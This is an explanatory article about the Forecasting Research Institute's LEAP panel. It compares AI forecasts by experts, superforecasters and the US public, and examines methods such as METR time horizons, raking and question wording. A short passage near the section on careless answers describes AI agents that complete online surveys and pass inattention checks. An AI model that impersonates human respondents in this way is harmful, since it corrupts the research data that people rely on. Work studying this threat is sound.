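# Comparing the general public's forecasts about AI with those of experts and superforecasters

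## What a public sample adds to an expert forecast

A parallel survey puts the same forecasting questions to two or more groups of people at about the same time. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run one about artificial intelligence, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly monthly since June 2025. LEAP surveys AI experts, members of the US public, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on other subjects. In its eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, all three groups forecast when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2030 for the experts, 2028 for the superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

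The experts' date of 2030 is a usable forecast without the other two dates. How much the public's 2037 adds depends on its intended use and on exactly what the respondents were forecasting.

### The eight-hour question

The measure behind the question comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 50% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which gives the chance of success at each task length. The 80%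 horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%. Success falls as tasks get longer, so a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon.

A model with an eight-hour horizon might not be able to do a programmer's day of work. The professionals METR times are new to each task, like a new hire or contractor, and someone who already knew the project would need less time. The tasks, which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, are also tidier than most jobs because they are self-contained and a computer can check the result. A respondent who pictured an AI doing a colleague's whole working day was imagining something harder than what METR measures, and could reasonably give a later date. That may partly explain the public's forecast of 2037.

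### How to read the answers

A forecast is a probability, a date or a quantity that someone can later check. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the forms that LEAP uses. For a yes-or-no event, respondents give a probability. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040. For some questions respondents give a single best estimate, and for most quantities they give quantiles. A quantile forecast is a value that the forecaster thinks the outcome will stay below with a stated probability, typically 25%, 50% or 75%.

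For the share of US work hours that people will do with help from generative AI in 2030, the median expert answers at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 9%, 18% and 28%. Someone who gives these numbers thinks there is a one in four chance that the share will be below 9%, an even chance that it will be below 18%, and a one in four chance that it will be above 28%. Similarly, an expert whose central answer for the eight-hour mark is 2030 thinks a model is as likely as not to reach it by then, which is a weaker claim than "it will happen in 2030". If a model reached it in 2027, whether the forecast was a poor one would depend on how much probability the expert had placed on the early years.

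A result like this involves two kinds of median that are easily confused. A person's median, or central estimate, is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. The group's median is the middle value when everyone's central estimates are put in order. "The median expert" is whoever is in the middle on that question, and will usually be someone else on the next. A group median is useful because a few extreme answers barely move it. If three people say 2028, 2030 and 2090, their average is 2049 and their median is 2030. But a group median hides disagreement. On work hours, a quarter of the experts had a central estimate of 9% or less and another quarter had one above 30%.

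Resolution criteria are the rules, fixed in advance, for judging a forecast. LEAP respondents see them before they answer. They matter a great deal for the eight-hour question because the answer depends on who does the measuring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon on METR's chart at about four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. (FRI's figure for the same model is three hours and six minutes, which is itself a reason to name the source exactly.) From the AI companies' own data on their research work, Naam gets 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments of his own, and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on its own research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October, which is fast growth but still far below 80%. Two people with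 identical views about the technology could therefore give dates years apart if one had METR's tasks in mind and the other had OpenAI's.

METR's measure also changes over time. On 20 November 2026, METR published a new capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks to the suite that existed when LEAP's panel answered. In later press coverage, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that frontier models can finish tasks of about a working week. That figure cannot settle the LEAP question without the success rate, because a model that completes week-long tasks 50% of the time may not complete eight-hour tasks 80% of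 the time.

Murphy and colleagues dropped one early question, on the use of AI in school lessons, because too many respondents had misread it despite careful drafting. Other outcomes can't be settled by any outside source, so FRI relies on the panel's own judgment. Its Wave 8 question about artificial general intelligence, for instance, depends on whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will one day agree that such a system exists.

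### Forecasts and attitudes

The same wave also included attitude questions. In one, 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive. No event could show that the 42% were mistaken, because two people can foresee the same future and disagree about whether it is good.

Some questions that look like forecasting questions belong with the questions about attitudes. In Wave 8, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public thought that AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, compared with 50.9% of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute describes these answers as forecasts, but nobody can score them because there is no agreed measure of meaningful relationships and no set date for measuring them. Murphy and colleagues make the same distinction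 between LEAP and a Pew Research Center survey, which collected opinions on AI's impact over the next twenty years without tying them to measurable outcomes.

Experts and the public may differ in how much they like AI without either group being wrong, but if one group forecasts 2030 for an event and the other forecasts 2037, one forecast will prove closer to the actual date. Murphy and colleagues warn that respondents sometimes use a forecasting question to express a preference, and LEAP offers prizes for accuracy partly to discourage this.

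### Who answers

LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy researchers, 339 of whom completed at least one of the first three waves. Experts here are people with professional knowledge of AI or its effects, and many do not build AI systems. Other surveys define experts differently, often as people who have published at machine-learning conferences.

The 60 superforecasters qualified through contests that were mainly about geopolitics rather than AI. Most of them finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored in the 2010s. The rest did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website. The third group is about 1,400 US adults, most of whom had already taken part in demanding FRI studies. FRI weights their answers to match the national population.

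Including superforecasters in a comparison of experts and the public can help separate the effect of knowing about AI from the effect of forecasting skill. Experts know more about AI than the public, but they probably also have more practice with probabilities. Superforecasters have that practice without the professional knowledge. If experts and superforecasters both forecast better than the public, either knowledge or practice could be the cause. If only superforecasters did, forecasting skill would seem more useful for this purpose than knowledge of AI.

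### Three meanings of "benchmark"

In AI research, a benchmark is usually a standard set of test tasks, such as METR's. People also call the public's answers a benchmark for the experts' answers, and they can mean at least three things by that.

A public sample provides a baseline for judging the accuracy of expert forecasts. Experts cost more to recruit, and policymakers give their views more weight, so their forecasts should be more accurate than those of ordinary adults who have read the same page of background. If they aren't, expertise hasn't improved accuracy on that question, though it may still help on others. A fair test compares medians with medians or individuals with individuals, because the pooled forecast of a crowd is more accurate than a large majority of its members, a well-known result that Murphy and colleagues point to. A single expert could therefore be less accurate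 than the median of 1,400 laypeople and still be a better forecaster than nearly all of them.

This use also requires patience, since nobody can score a forecast before the outcome is known, so FRI asks about near dates as well as distant ones. In Wave 8 the panel also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added Mythos Preview at three hours and six minutes. If that measurement stands, the public's median was too low, and the experts' would be too low if another model beat Mythos Preview by 20 minutes. The public comes out behind, but the three medians were within half an hour of each other, while this one model raised the best figure by more than an hour and a half.

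A public forecast also measures what people expect, whether or not they are right, and expectations shape plans. A student who thinks AI will not manage a day-long programming task until 2037 may choose a different degree from one who thinks 2028, even if 2037 turns out to be badly wrong. Measuring expectations requires a sample that resembles the population, which matters much less when the public forecast is only a benchmark for experts. Most adults, though, have presumably never heard of METR and had no view about eight-hour software tasks until a survey asked for one. They may have come up with 2037 on the spot, so it would be rash to assume that anyone was planning around it. Weighting the sample cannot fix this. Questions about things people meet in daily life, such as driverless taxis or help with office work, are less prone to this problem.

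The third meaning concerns the survey itself. LEAP gives all respondents the same background text and, where one exists, a recent value of the quantity they are to forecast. If experts then answer much as laypeople do, they may have drawn their answers mostly from that information rather than from their own expertise. The two time-horizon questions illustrate this. On the 2026 question, all three groups forecast roughly double the record at the time, 1.5 hours, which a person can do without knowing anything about AI. On the date question, their forecasts differed by up to nine years.

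The two answers look odder when compared. Each group's figure for December 2026 and its median year can be used to calculate the pace of progress it implies between that month and the end of the median year.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
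| Implied doubling time after 2026 | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 7.8 years |

For the remaining months of 2026, the same people expected a doubling every seven or eight months. According to Newsroom America, METR's chart has shown a doubling about every four months. The public's answers therefore imply that progress nearly stops in January 2027, and the experts' answers imply a milder slowdown then. This calculation is rough because the median respondent on one question may not be the median respondent on the other. Some respondents may also have good reasons to expect a slowdown, but it seems unlikely that so many people in all three groups expected a sharp one at the turn of the year. It is more likely that people reason differently when they extend a number than when they name a date. The experts' answers show the mismatch too, so it is hard to attribute to ignorance of AI, as one might have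 done with only the public's answers.

Agreement between the groups is ambiguous evidence. The experts may have leaned on the background text, the text may have held what anyone needed and laypeople used it sensibly, or eight months may leave little room to disagree. Disagreement could arise because some of the public were not paying attention. Murphy and colleagues tested this for the first three waves by comparing members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had not. Neither set systematically expected more AI progress than the other, so carelessness explains at most part of why the public forecast slower progress.

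### From single surveys to repeated waves

Researchers began to make such comparisons in earnest around 2018, asking when AI would match people at most or all tasks. Toby Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* compared specialists with laypeople interested in the subject, and Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* used an online poll of US adults. Each surveyed people only once, and the dates they gave were mostly decades away, so few of the forecasts could be checked. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), experts and superforecasters forecast both long-term risks and events only a few years away, and the near-term forecasts have since allowed a first check of accuracy. FRI plans to run LEAP with the same panel for at least three years, and Wave 8 already repeated a Wave 1 question about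 how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. FRI can therefore track how the same people change their minds as evidence comes in, which isn't possible with separate surveys of different people.

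## How each group is recruited, paid and weighted

FRI had far more trouble recruiting experts for LEAP than superforecasters. About 7% of the roughly 4,000 experts it listed completed a survey, while 60 of the 67 superforecasters it invited took part. A group's median represents experts or the public at large only as far as the people who answered resemble the rest of that population.

### Finding the experts

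FRI wanted the sort of people a policymaker would consult, and it looked for them in four communities. For each community it compiled a sampling frame, meaning a list of people it could invite. Murphy and colleagues set out where the names came from:

- Computer scientists were the most-cited authors in AI, picked across age bands so that the list was not all senior professors, and authors of the top-rated papers at leading machine-learning conferences.
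- Economists included highly cited authors on AI and technology and members of the US Economic Experts Panel, a standing poll of prominent economists.
- Industry staff were credited contributors to the most advanced models, or technical employees of AI companies that had raised at least $500 million.
- For policy, FRI listed 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within them, and picked five researchers at random from each where it could find that many.

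Too few people replied, so FRI widened the search. It went back to think tanks with low response rates for more names, and it added speakers and listed attendees from economics conferences on AI. It also asked each person it had invited to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, so that the recommendations wouldn't all be like-minded friends. This produced 172 more invitations.

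| Community | Initial frame | Full frame | Completed a survey | Share of full frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 454 | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 391 | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 561 | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 367 | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

These counts group people by the list on which FRI found them, and total 280. The full expert group of 339 presumably also includes people who were recommended. FRI then regrouped everyone by current job, since a computer scientist known for published papers may now work at an AI company. This gave 76 computer scientists, 76 industry staff, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers.

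Industry staff were the hardest to recruit, and only 20 of the 76 work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. FRI found little sign that the four communities forecast differently, which makes this shortage less of a concern. *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, compared every pair of communities on each suitable question and found statistically significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance alone would produce about 20. With only 60 to 120 people in each community, though, the comparisons could easily miss a modest difference between, say, economists and industry staff.

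### Finding the superforecasters and the public

The superforecasters were the easiest group to recruit. Good Judgment Inc., which keeps the list of superforecasters, supplied the names, and nine in ten of those invited joined.

The public sample comes from CloudResearch Connect, an opt-in panel of people who have signed up to take online surveys for pay. FRI invited about 2,600 people who had been highly engaged in its earlier projects, some of which had run for weeks. To fill gaps in the resulting sample, it ran two more recruitment drives, one for Republicans over 50 and one for people with a high school education, including those who had started college but not finished a degree.

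Most of these people had therefore volunteered twice, first for paid surveys in general and then for FRI's unusually demanding ones. This helps a forecasting study because they are used to giving probabilities and are likely to read the instructions. But few Americans would take these surveys for fun or for $8, and those who would may differ from the rest of the public in other ways too.

### Pay and time

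FRI pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of twelve surveys. It pays members of the public for each survey at the platform's usual rate. All three groups can also win prizes for accurate forecasts and for well-argued reasons.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per survey | $166.67 | $83.33 | $8 |
| Median time per survey | 44 minutes | 90 minutes | 29 minutes |
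| Pay per hour at the median time | $227 | $56 | $17 |

The hourly figures are rough. Murphy and colleagues put the public's rate at $13.71 an hour, which implies that each survey takes 35 minutes. LEAP's timer stops whenever a respondent leaves the survey page, even to look something up, so surveys take longer than recorded and the actual hourly rates are lower.

Superforecasters, whose rate of pay was between those of the other two groups, spent the most time. Each wave has five or six forecasting questions, each with a box for written reasons. At the median, superforecasters spent at least 15 minutes on each question, experts seven to nine minutes and the public about five. Superforecasters also wrote more: 47% of their explanations were longer than 100 words, compared with 25% of the experts'. These differences make it harder to use superforecasters to separate forecasting skill from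 knowledge of AI. If superforecasters turn out to be more accurate than experts, the reason may be their skill, the extra 46 minutes they spent, or both.

Hurried members of the public may take the current value printed in the question and raise it slightly. For AI-assisted work hours, the printed value was 2%, and the median forecast for 2030 was 10% among the public and 18% among experts. The public's lower forecast could come from staying close to the printed value or from a considered belief that adoption will be slow. The earlier finding that careful and careless laypeople expect similar progress is some evidence against the first explanation.

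Pay also affects who joins. People earning an AI company's salary have little financial reason to spend 44 minutes on a survey for $167, so those who do are probably interested in the exercise. For members of the public, the $8 for half an hour may be the only reason to take part, and it rewards finishing quickly. The accuracy prizes encourage careful answers, but only weakly, since most depend on events months or years away.

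### How raking works

FRI weights the answers by raking, a standard method in opinion polling that adjusts respondents' weights until the sample matches known population shares on several traits.

Suppose that 100 people answer a survey. Seventy are under 50 and 60 have a degree, while in the population half are under 50 and 40% have a degree. The pollster first corrects for age, multiplying the weight of everyone under 50 by 50/70 and of everyone else by 50/30. Graduates now make up 62% of the weighted sample, so the pollster multiplies every graduate's weight by 40/61.9 and every non-graduate's by 60/38.1. This corrects the share of graduates but leaves 52% of the weighted sample under 50. The pollster then repeats both corrections, and the errors shrink each time. After the second round, both traits match the population to within a tenth of a percentage point.

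| | Respondents | After age step | After education step | After two rounds | Weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40 | 28.6 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 0.44 |
| Under 50, no degree | 30 | 21.4 | 33.8 | 32.4 | 1.08 |
| 50 or over, degree | 20 | 33.3 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 1.12 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 10 | 16.7 | 26.3 | 27.6 | 2.76 |

If 60% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates expect an event, the raw result is 48% and the weighted result is 42%. If graduates and non-graduates gave the same answers, weighting would not change the result.

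Raking requires only the population total for each trait, not for every combination of traits. That suits LEAP, which rakes its public sample on age, gender, race or ethnicity, household income, education and party. The party shares come from the Pew Research Center and the rest from census data, so no single source gives the number of, say, older, low-income Republicans without a degree.

Raking can make the result depend heavily on a few people. In the bottom row of the example, ten people supply more than a quarter of the result, and each counts about six times as much as a young graduate. If two of the ten have unusual views, they will skew the estimate. Weights this uneven leave the 100 respondents about as informative as 70 equally weighted ones. This is a good reason to recruit more people from groups with few respondents before relying on the weights, as FRI did with older Republicans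 and people without degrees.

### What the weights corrected among experts

Because there is no census of AI experts, FRI weights its experts to match the people on its initial invitation list. It gives each of the four communities a quarter of the total weight, and also matches on age, experience, gender, continent, education, employment at a top AI lab and ties to Effective Altruism. Effective Altruism is a movement concerned with doing as much good as possible, and many of its members work on catastrophic risks from AI. FRI defined ties to it broadly, counting anyone who has received funding from the movement or who works on AI safety.

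| | Invited | Answered Wave 1 | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties to Effective Altruism | 14% | 28% | 12% |
| Works at a top AI lab | 18% | 8% | 16% |

People with ties to Effective Altruism made up about twice as large a share of respondents as of invitees, while staff at top labs made up less than half as large a share. Weighting nearly corrects both imbalances by giving respondents with Effective Altruism ties an average weight of just under one half and those from top labs an average weight of two.

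These corrections barely changed the forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared the weighted and unweighted medians on every question in the first three waves and measured each difference relative to the spread of answers. The typical difference was about zero, and the largest was 0.38 standard deviations for experts and 0.21 for the public. So the surplus of Effective Altruists on the panel had little effect on the main results.

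The weighted sample may still be biased. Raking assumes that within each trait the people who answered resemble those who did not. A lab researcher who will spend 44 minutes a month on forecasts may see the future quite differently from a colleague who deleted the invitation, and doubling the researcher's weight does not add the colleague's views. FRI has no data on how interested the people on its list are in forecasting, how much they like quantifying their beliefs, or how exciting they find AI, so it cannot weight on any of these traits. They could matter more than the ones in the table, because more than nine in ten of the listed experts are missing from the sample.

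Other expert surveys have the same problem. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, warns that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond. It therefore reports results for academia, industry and AI safety separately. Readers can then see whether the groups differ, but the results still leave out everyone who ignored the invitation.

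### A check against Pew's survey

Comparing LEAP's public with a sample recruited by a stricter method is one way to check whether it resembles the country. In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults from a probability-based panel, whose members are selected at random from the whole population and cannot sign up on their own. People who are selected can still refuse, so the panel doesn't represent the country perfectly, but it doesn't start from people who went looking for paid surveys. Pew also surveyed 1,013 AI experts, whom it could not select at random because no complete list of AI experts exists. It published both sets of results in April 2025.

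LEAP's Wave 8 and Pew's survey both asked about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The LEAP figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a later study of the public and AI practitioners, reports the Pew figures.

| Expect a positive effect | Experts | Public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | 57.5% | 42.0% | 15.5 points |
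| Pew, 2024 | 56% | 17% | 39 points |

The experts' answers are almost identical in LEAP and Pew, while the public's differ by 25 points. Chance cannot explain the public's gap, since the margin of error is about three points for a sample of 1,000 and smaller for Pew's. Judging by LEAP alone, experts are moderately more hopeful than the public, but judging by Pew alone, the two groups hardly agree.

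The matching expert figures don't establish that the two questions are equivalent for the public, so the opt-in sample may not explain the whole difference. How many people call an effect positive depends on the other answers offered. An option such as "equally good and bad" or "not sure" attracts people without a firm view, who are probably much more common among the public than among experts. Two questionnaires that treat such people differently could therefore produce the same figure for experts and very different ones for laypeople. Asked whether AI will make people better or worse at difficult decisions, 36.9% of LEAP's public said better and 39% said worse, and the 24% who said neither give a rough idea of how large this group is. Answer options could explain the full difference on the 20-year question only if a quarter of Pew's whole sample chose something else there but would have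 chosen "positive" on LEAP's form. That is a lot, but a smaller effect of the same kind is quite plausible.

The surveys were also more than a year apart, and AI improved a great deal in that time, so Americans may have come to view it more favourably. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, the one newer comparison available here, only 10% of the public and 33% of practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, both well below Pew's figures. The samples and questions were different, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that the public had moved towards LEAP's 42%.

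By Wave 8, LEAP's respondents had also been answering questions about AI for months and had read background material with each one. That could change their opinions of the technology, but it seems to have had little effect on how important they think it is. On a ten-point scale of AI's impact by 2040, the public's average rating rose by only 0.07 between Wave 1 and Wave 8.

Most likely, several of these factors contributed, and the sample contributed most. People who take online surveys for money work at a computer, and they probably use AI tools more than most adults do and are more comfortable with them. LEAP's weights include age, education and party but not AI use, so they would not correct for this difference. Pew's survey is the better guide to the attitudes of Americans in general.

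The effect on LEAP's forecasts is harder to judge. If people who like AI also expect it to advance faster, a more representative sample would have forecast even slower progress, and LEAP understates the gap between the public and experts. But some people fear AI because they expect it to advance quickly, so LEAP could instead overstate the gap.

### Who drops out

A panel that surveys the same people repeatedly can become less representative over time, because those who leave may differ from those who stay. LEAP's losses were heaviest at the start. Murphy and colleagues report that the number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2, and then by only 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. Between Waves 2 and 3, the number fell by 3.8% among the public, 1.7% among economists and 7.2% among policy researchers. Participation by the public had also fallen early. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025)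 includes answers from 1,022 of the roughly 1,400 members of the public who took part in at least some of the early waves, and from 58 of the 60 superforecasters.

Wave 8 came about nine months after Wave 1, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both. The two groups had 399 members in the early waves, so at least 66% of those who answered Wave 1 also answered Wave 8. For comparison, the British Election Study (2024), which the polling company YouGov carries out with a large panel of voters, kept 64.8% of its respondents between two waves ten months apart in 2018 and 2019. Only 10.6% of the people in its first wave took all of the first 15. LEAP will face the same attrition over its planned run.

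When FRI reports how views have changed, it can restrict the comparison to people who answered both times. This prevents people who joined or left between surveys from creating a false trend, but the trend then describes only those who stayed. For example, an expert who decided in late 2025 that AI was overblown and stopped responding would be left out.

### Careless and machine-written answers

FRI excludes low-effort respondents, defined as those who took less than 15 minutes per survey on average and wrote fewer than ten words per explanation. It requires both conditions because some experts finish quickly by skipping questions on which they have inside information. Over the first three waves, the rule removed two experts and 35 members of the public, or 2.5% of the public sample. The rule is lenient, since someone who finishes each survey in eight minutes but writes a dozen words per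 explanation stays in.

The rule is also designed to catch lazy humans. An AI model can write a hundred sensible words about drug approvals in seconds, and a program can wait 20 minutes before pressing "submit". Sean Westwood alerted survey researchers to this threat in a 2025 paper in the journal PNAS, which described an AI agent that completes online surveys and passes the usual checks for inattention.

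The tools have since become cheaper. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) describes a test of AI agents on an online survey about AI that was originally written for people. Respondents had to type up to five words they associated with AI, rate their trust in it and their knowledge of it, and justify the knowledge rating in writing. The researchers recorded the time spent on each word and included a visual trap, a picture that resembles a famous optical illusion but is not one. They are pessimistic about keeping such agents out of surveys.

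It is hard to enrol many fake accounts in LEAP because FRI drew the panel mostly from its own past participants. A more likely problem is that a genuine respondent pastes the question into a chatbot and copies the answer. FRI's prizes for accuracy and good explanations do nothing to discourage this, and they reward it if the chatbot forecasts better than the respondent. Experts and superforecasters can do the same. So can members of a probability-based panel, since random selection determines who receives the survey but not whether they answer it themselves.

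Respondents who consult the same few chatbots will probably give similar answers whichever group they belong to. This would shrink the measured gap between the public and the experts even if nobody's opinion had changed.

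## How the wording and format of a question change the answers

The wording of a question can also widen or close the measured gap between experts and the public even if nobody's beliefs change. Suppose FRI had asked about sales of "AI-discovered drugs". A chemist might count only molecules that a model had proposed, while a layperson might count any drug whose maker had used AI somewhere. Their forecasts would differ even if they expected the same future. Murphy and colleagues therefore specified that a drug counts if its developers made significant use of AI in a process that probably could not have happened without post-2022 capabilities.

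Besides defining terms, a survey has to give laypeople the facts about the present that specialists already know and settle in advance who will decide the outcome. A vague term does little harm if the outcome is measured in the same vague way. FRI asked what share of US adults would report using AI for companionship every day, and it relied on a poll that let respondents decide what companionship meant, so forecasters only had to predict how people would answer a similar poll.

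### One LEAP question from start to finish

FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research group, uses to test AI models. In Wave 1, FRI asked respondents to forecast the highest accuracy any model would have achieved on it by 1 January of 2026, 2028 and 2031. It told them that the problems were original and unpublished, that an expert mathematician typically needs hours or days to solve one, and that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

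They then saw the baseline. As of 16 April 2025 the best result was 19%, by a model called o4-mini. FRI also broke the problems down by difficulty and gave the scores of an earlier model, o3-mini.

| Tier | Knowledge needed | Share of problems | Solved by o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top undergraduate or olympiad level | 25% | 15.6% |
| 2 | Serious graduate-level background | 50% | 6.8% |
| 3 | Expert in the relevant specialism | 25% | 5.8% |

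Epoch was adding a fourth, harder tier at the time, and FRI told respondents to ignore it.

FRI's staff will confirm Epoch's published results and use them to decide the outcome. If Epoch changes the problems, other than by adding the fourth tier, FRI will commission a test on the April 2025 version. If Epoch stops reporting results, perhaps because models solve more than 90% of the problems, FRI will settle the figure with at least three experts from outside the panel. If a model was trained on the problems, FRI may adjust or disqualify its score.

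For each date, respondents gave their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, nine numbers in all. They could drag points on a chart or type the numbers in. Because a record can't fall, FRI raised any forecast below 19% to 19%. It also threw out answers whose percentiles were in the wrong order. Across all of LEAP's questions, checks like these changed or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts.

A layperson can produce a sensible answer from this page alone, and some respondents seem to have used little else. One justified a high forecast by noting that the best score had gone from 0% to 19% in under a year. Another argued that existing models might already score well over 30% with enough computing power, but that Epoch would run the official tests in its usual way. Making that argument requires knowing something from outside the page, that a model's score depends on how much computing power the tester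 uses. Although both groups saw the same page, their forecasts still differed, with the median expert forecasting 75% for the end of 2030 and the median member of the public 50%.

### What a printed baseline does

If a question doesn't give the current value, a forecast reflects both what people think is true now and how much they expect it to change. Someone who wrongly believes that AI already helps with 30% of work hours might forecast 35% for 2030 and look like an optimist while expecting almost no growth. Including the current value in the question removes this problem, but the forecasts then depend on FRI's number being right.

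FRI's 2% baseline for work hours in September 2024 was probably wrong. FRI described it as the average of a range in a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, but the range printed just above it was 1.3% to 5.4%, whose midpoint is about 3.4%. FRI had taken the 2% from an earlier version of the study. A later version put the range at 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%.

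| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast for 2030 | 18% | 10% |
| Multiple of the 2% that respondents saw | 9 | 5 |
| Multiple of the revised 4.1% | 4.4 | 2.4 |

Murphy and colleagues describe the experts' forecast as a more than fourfold rise, which is correct for the revised baseline of 4.1%. But the experts were shown a baseline of 2%, so they were forecasting a ninefold rise. We can't tell from the answers whether respondents were thinking in multiples or about how many people could plausibly use AI at work by 2030. If they were thinking in multiples, a baseline of 4.1% would have led the experts to about 37% and the public to about 21%, doubling the gap between them from 8 points to 16. If they were thinking about how many people could use AI, the baseline would have mattered much less.

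The error will also affect the scoring. FRI plans to resolve the question with a future edition of the same study, or a similar one, using the midpoint if the study gives a range. If the newer method produces higher figures, forecasts that started from 2% will tend to be too low for a reason unrelated to AI. The public's forecasts were already lower than the experts', so the public would look worse partly because of an outdated number.

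Two other baselines had smaller faults. FRI estimated that driverless cars provided 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024 by dividing the rides that the driverless taxi company Waymo reported in April 2025 by an estimate of all daily rides in 2024. The mismatch in dates matters because one respondent estimated that Waymo's rides grew 8.5-fold in the year to March 2025, which means doubling about every four months. In a question on employment, FRI printed a 2024 total for blue-collar jobs of 4.53 million instead of 4.18 million. The wrong total implies growth of 11% in a year, although the growth rate printed below the table, 2.67%, was correct.

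Background text can also contain other people's forecasts. For the question on AI's share of US electricity, FRI quoted an Epoch estimate that AI could use on the order of 10% by 2030. The median expert then forecast 7%. Laypeople who read the same page also saw Epoch's specialist estimate before making their own forecasts.

FRI could measure these effects by giving randomly chosen respondents different baselines. A LEAP author has written that the survey tests the effects of framing and of how it collects answers, and that the results will follow.

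### The school-hours question

The question on school lessons that FRI dropped, from Wave 3, asked what percentage of weekly lesson time American schoolchildren would spend using AI tutoring or teaching tools by the end of 2027 and of 2030. Respondents interpreted it in opposing ways, though Murphy and colleagues don't say what the interpretations were.

The background text may have led some respondents to forecast the share of pupils using AI instead of the share of lesson time. There was no official figure for lesson time, so FRI supplied related facts, including that 75% of schoolchildren worldwide had used AI and that 49% of American ones used ChatGPT for schoolwork at least weekly. Both figures are shares of pupils. If two people expected every pupil in the country to use an AI tutor for one hour of a 28-hour school week, the one thinking about lesson time would correctly answer under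 4%, while the one thinking about pupils would answer 100%.

Dropping the question was the right decision, because no weighting or statistical test can separate people who expect different things from people who understood the question differently. FRI found the problem because it collects written explanations along with the forecasts. A survey that collected only numbers might have reported the confusion as disagreement.

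### The progress-scenario question

A subtler problem affected one of LEAP's most quoted results. In Wave 1, FRI described three levels of AI capability that the world might reach by the end of 2030. The descriptions run to several pages and include these details.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person eight hours | AI handles almost all that take up to five days | No human freelancer can outperform AI |
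| Household robots | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home, as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Novels | Need heavy human rewriting | Publishable after normal editing | Good enough for a major prize |

FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress in both its report and its announcement.

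Yarrow Bouchard objected to this in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), pointing out that a forecast of Joe Biden's share of the vote is not a forecast of his chance of winning. The pseudonymous blogger titotal then worked through the difference in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts*. An expert could have been forecasting the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer, or the share of panelists who will give that answer.

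In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert also thinks a panel is 90% likely to pick "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% likely to pick it by mistake if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is therefore 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. If the expert instead expects 90% of individual panelists to choose "rapid" in a rapid world and 20% in a slower one, the expected share of panelists choosing it is also 36%. (titotal, with slightly different figures for a panel of 57, gets 35%.) Both answers would match the expert's 23% forecast only if the expert expected every panelist to judge correctly.

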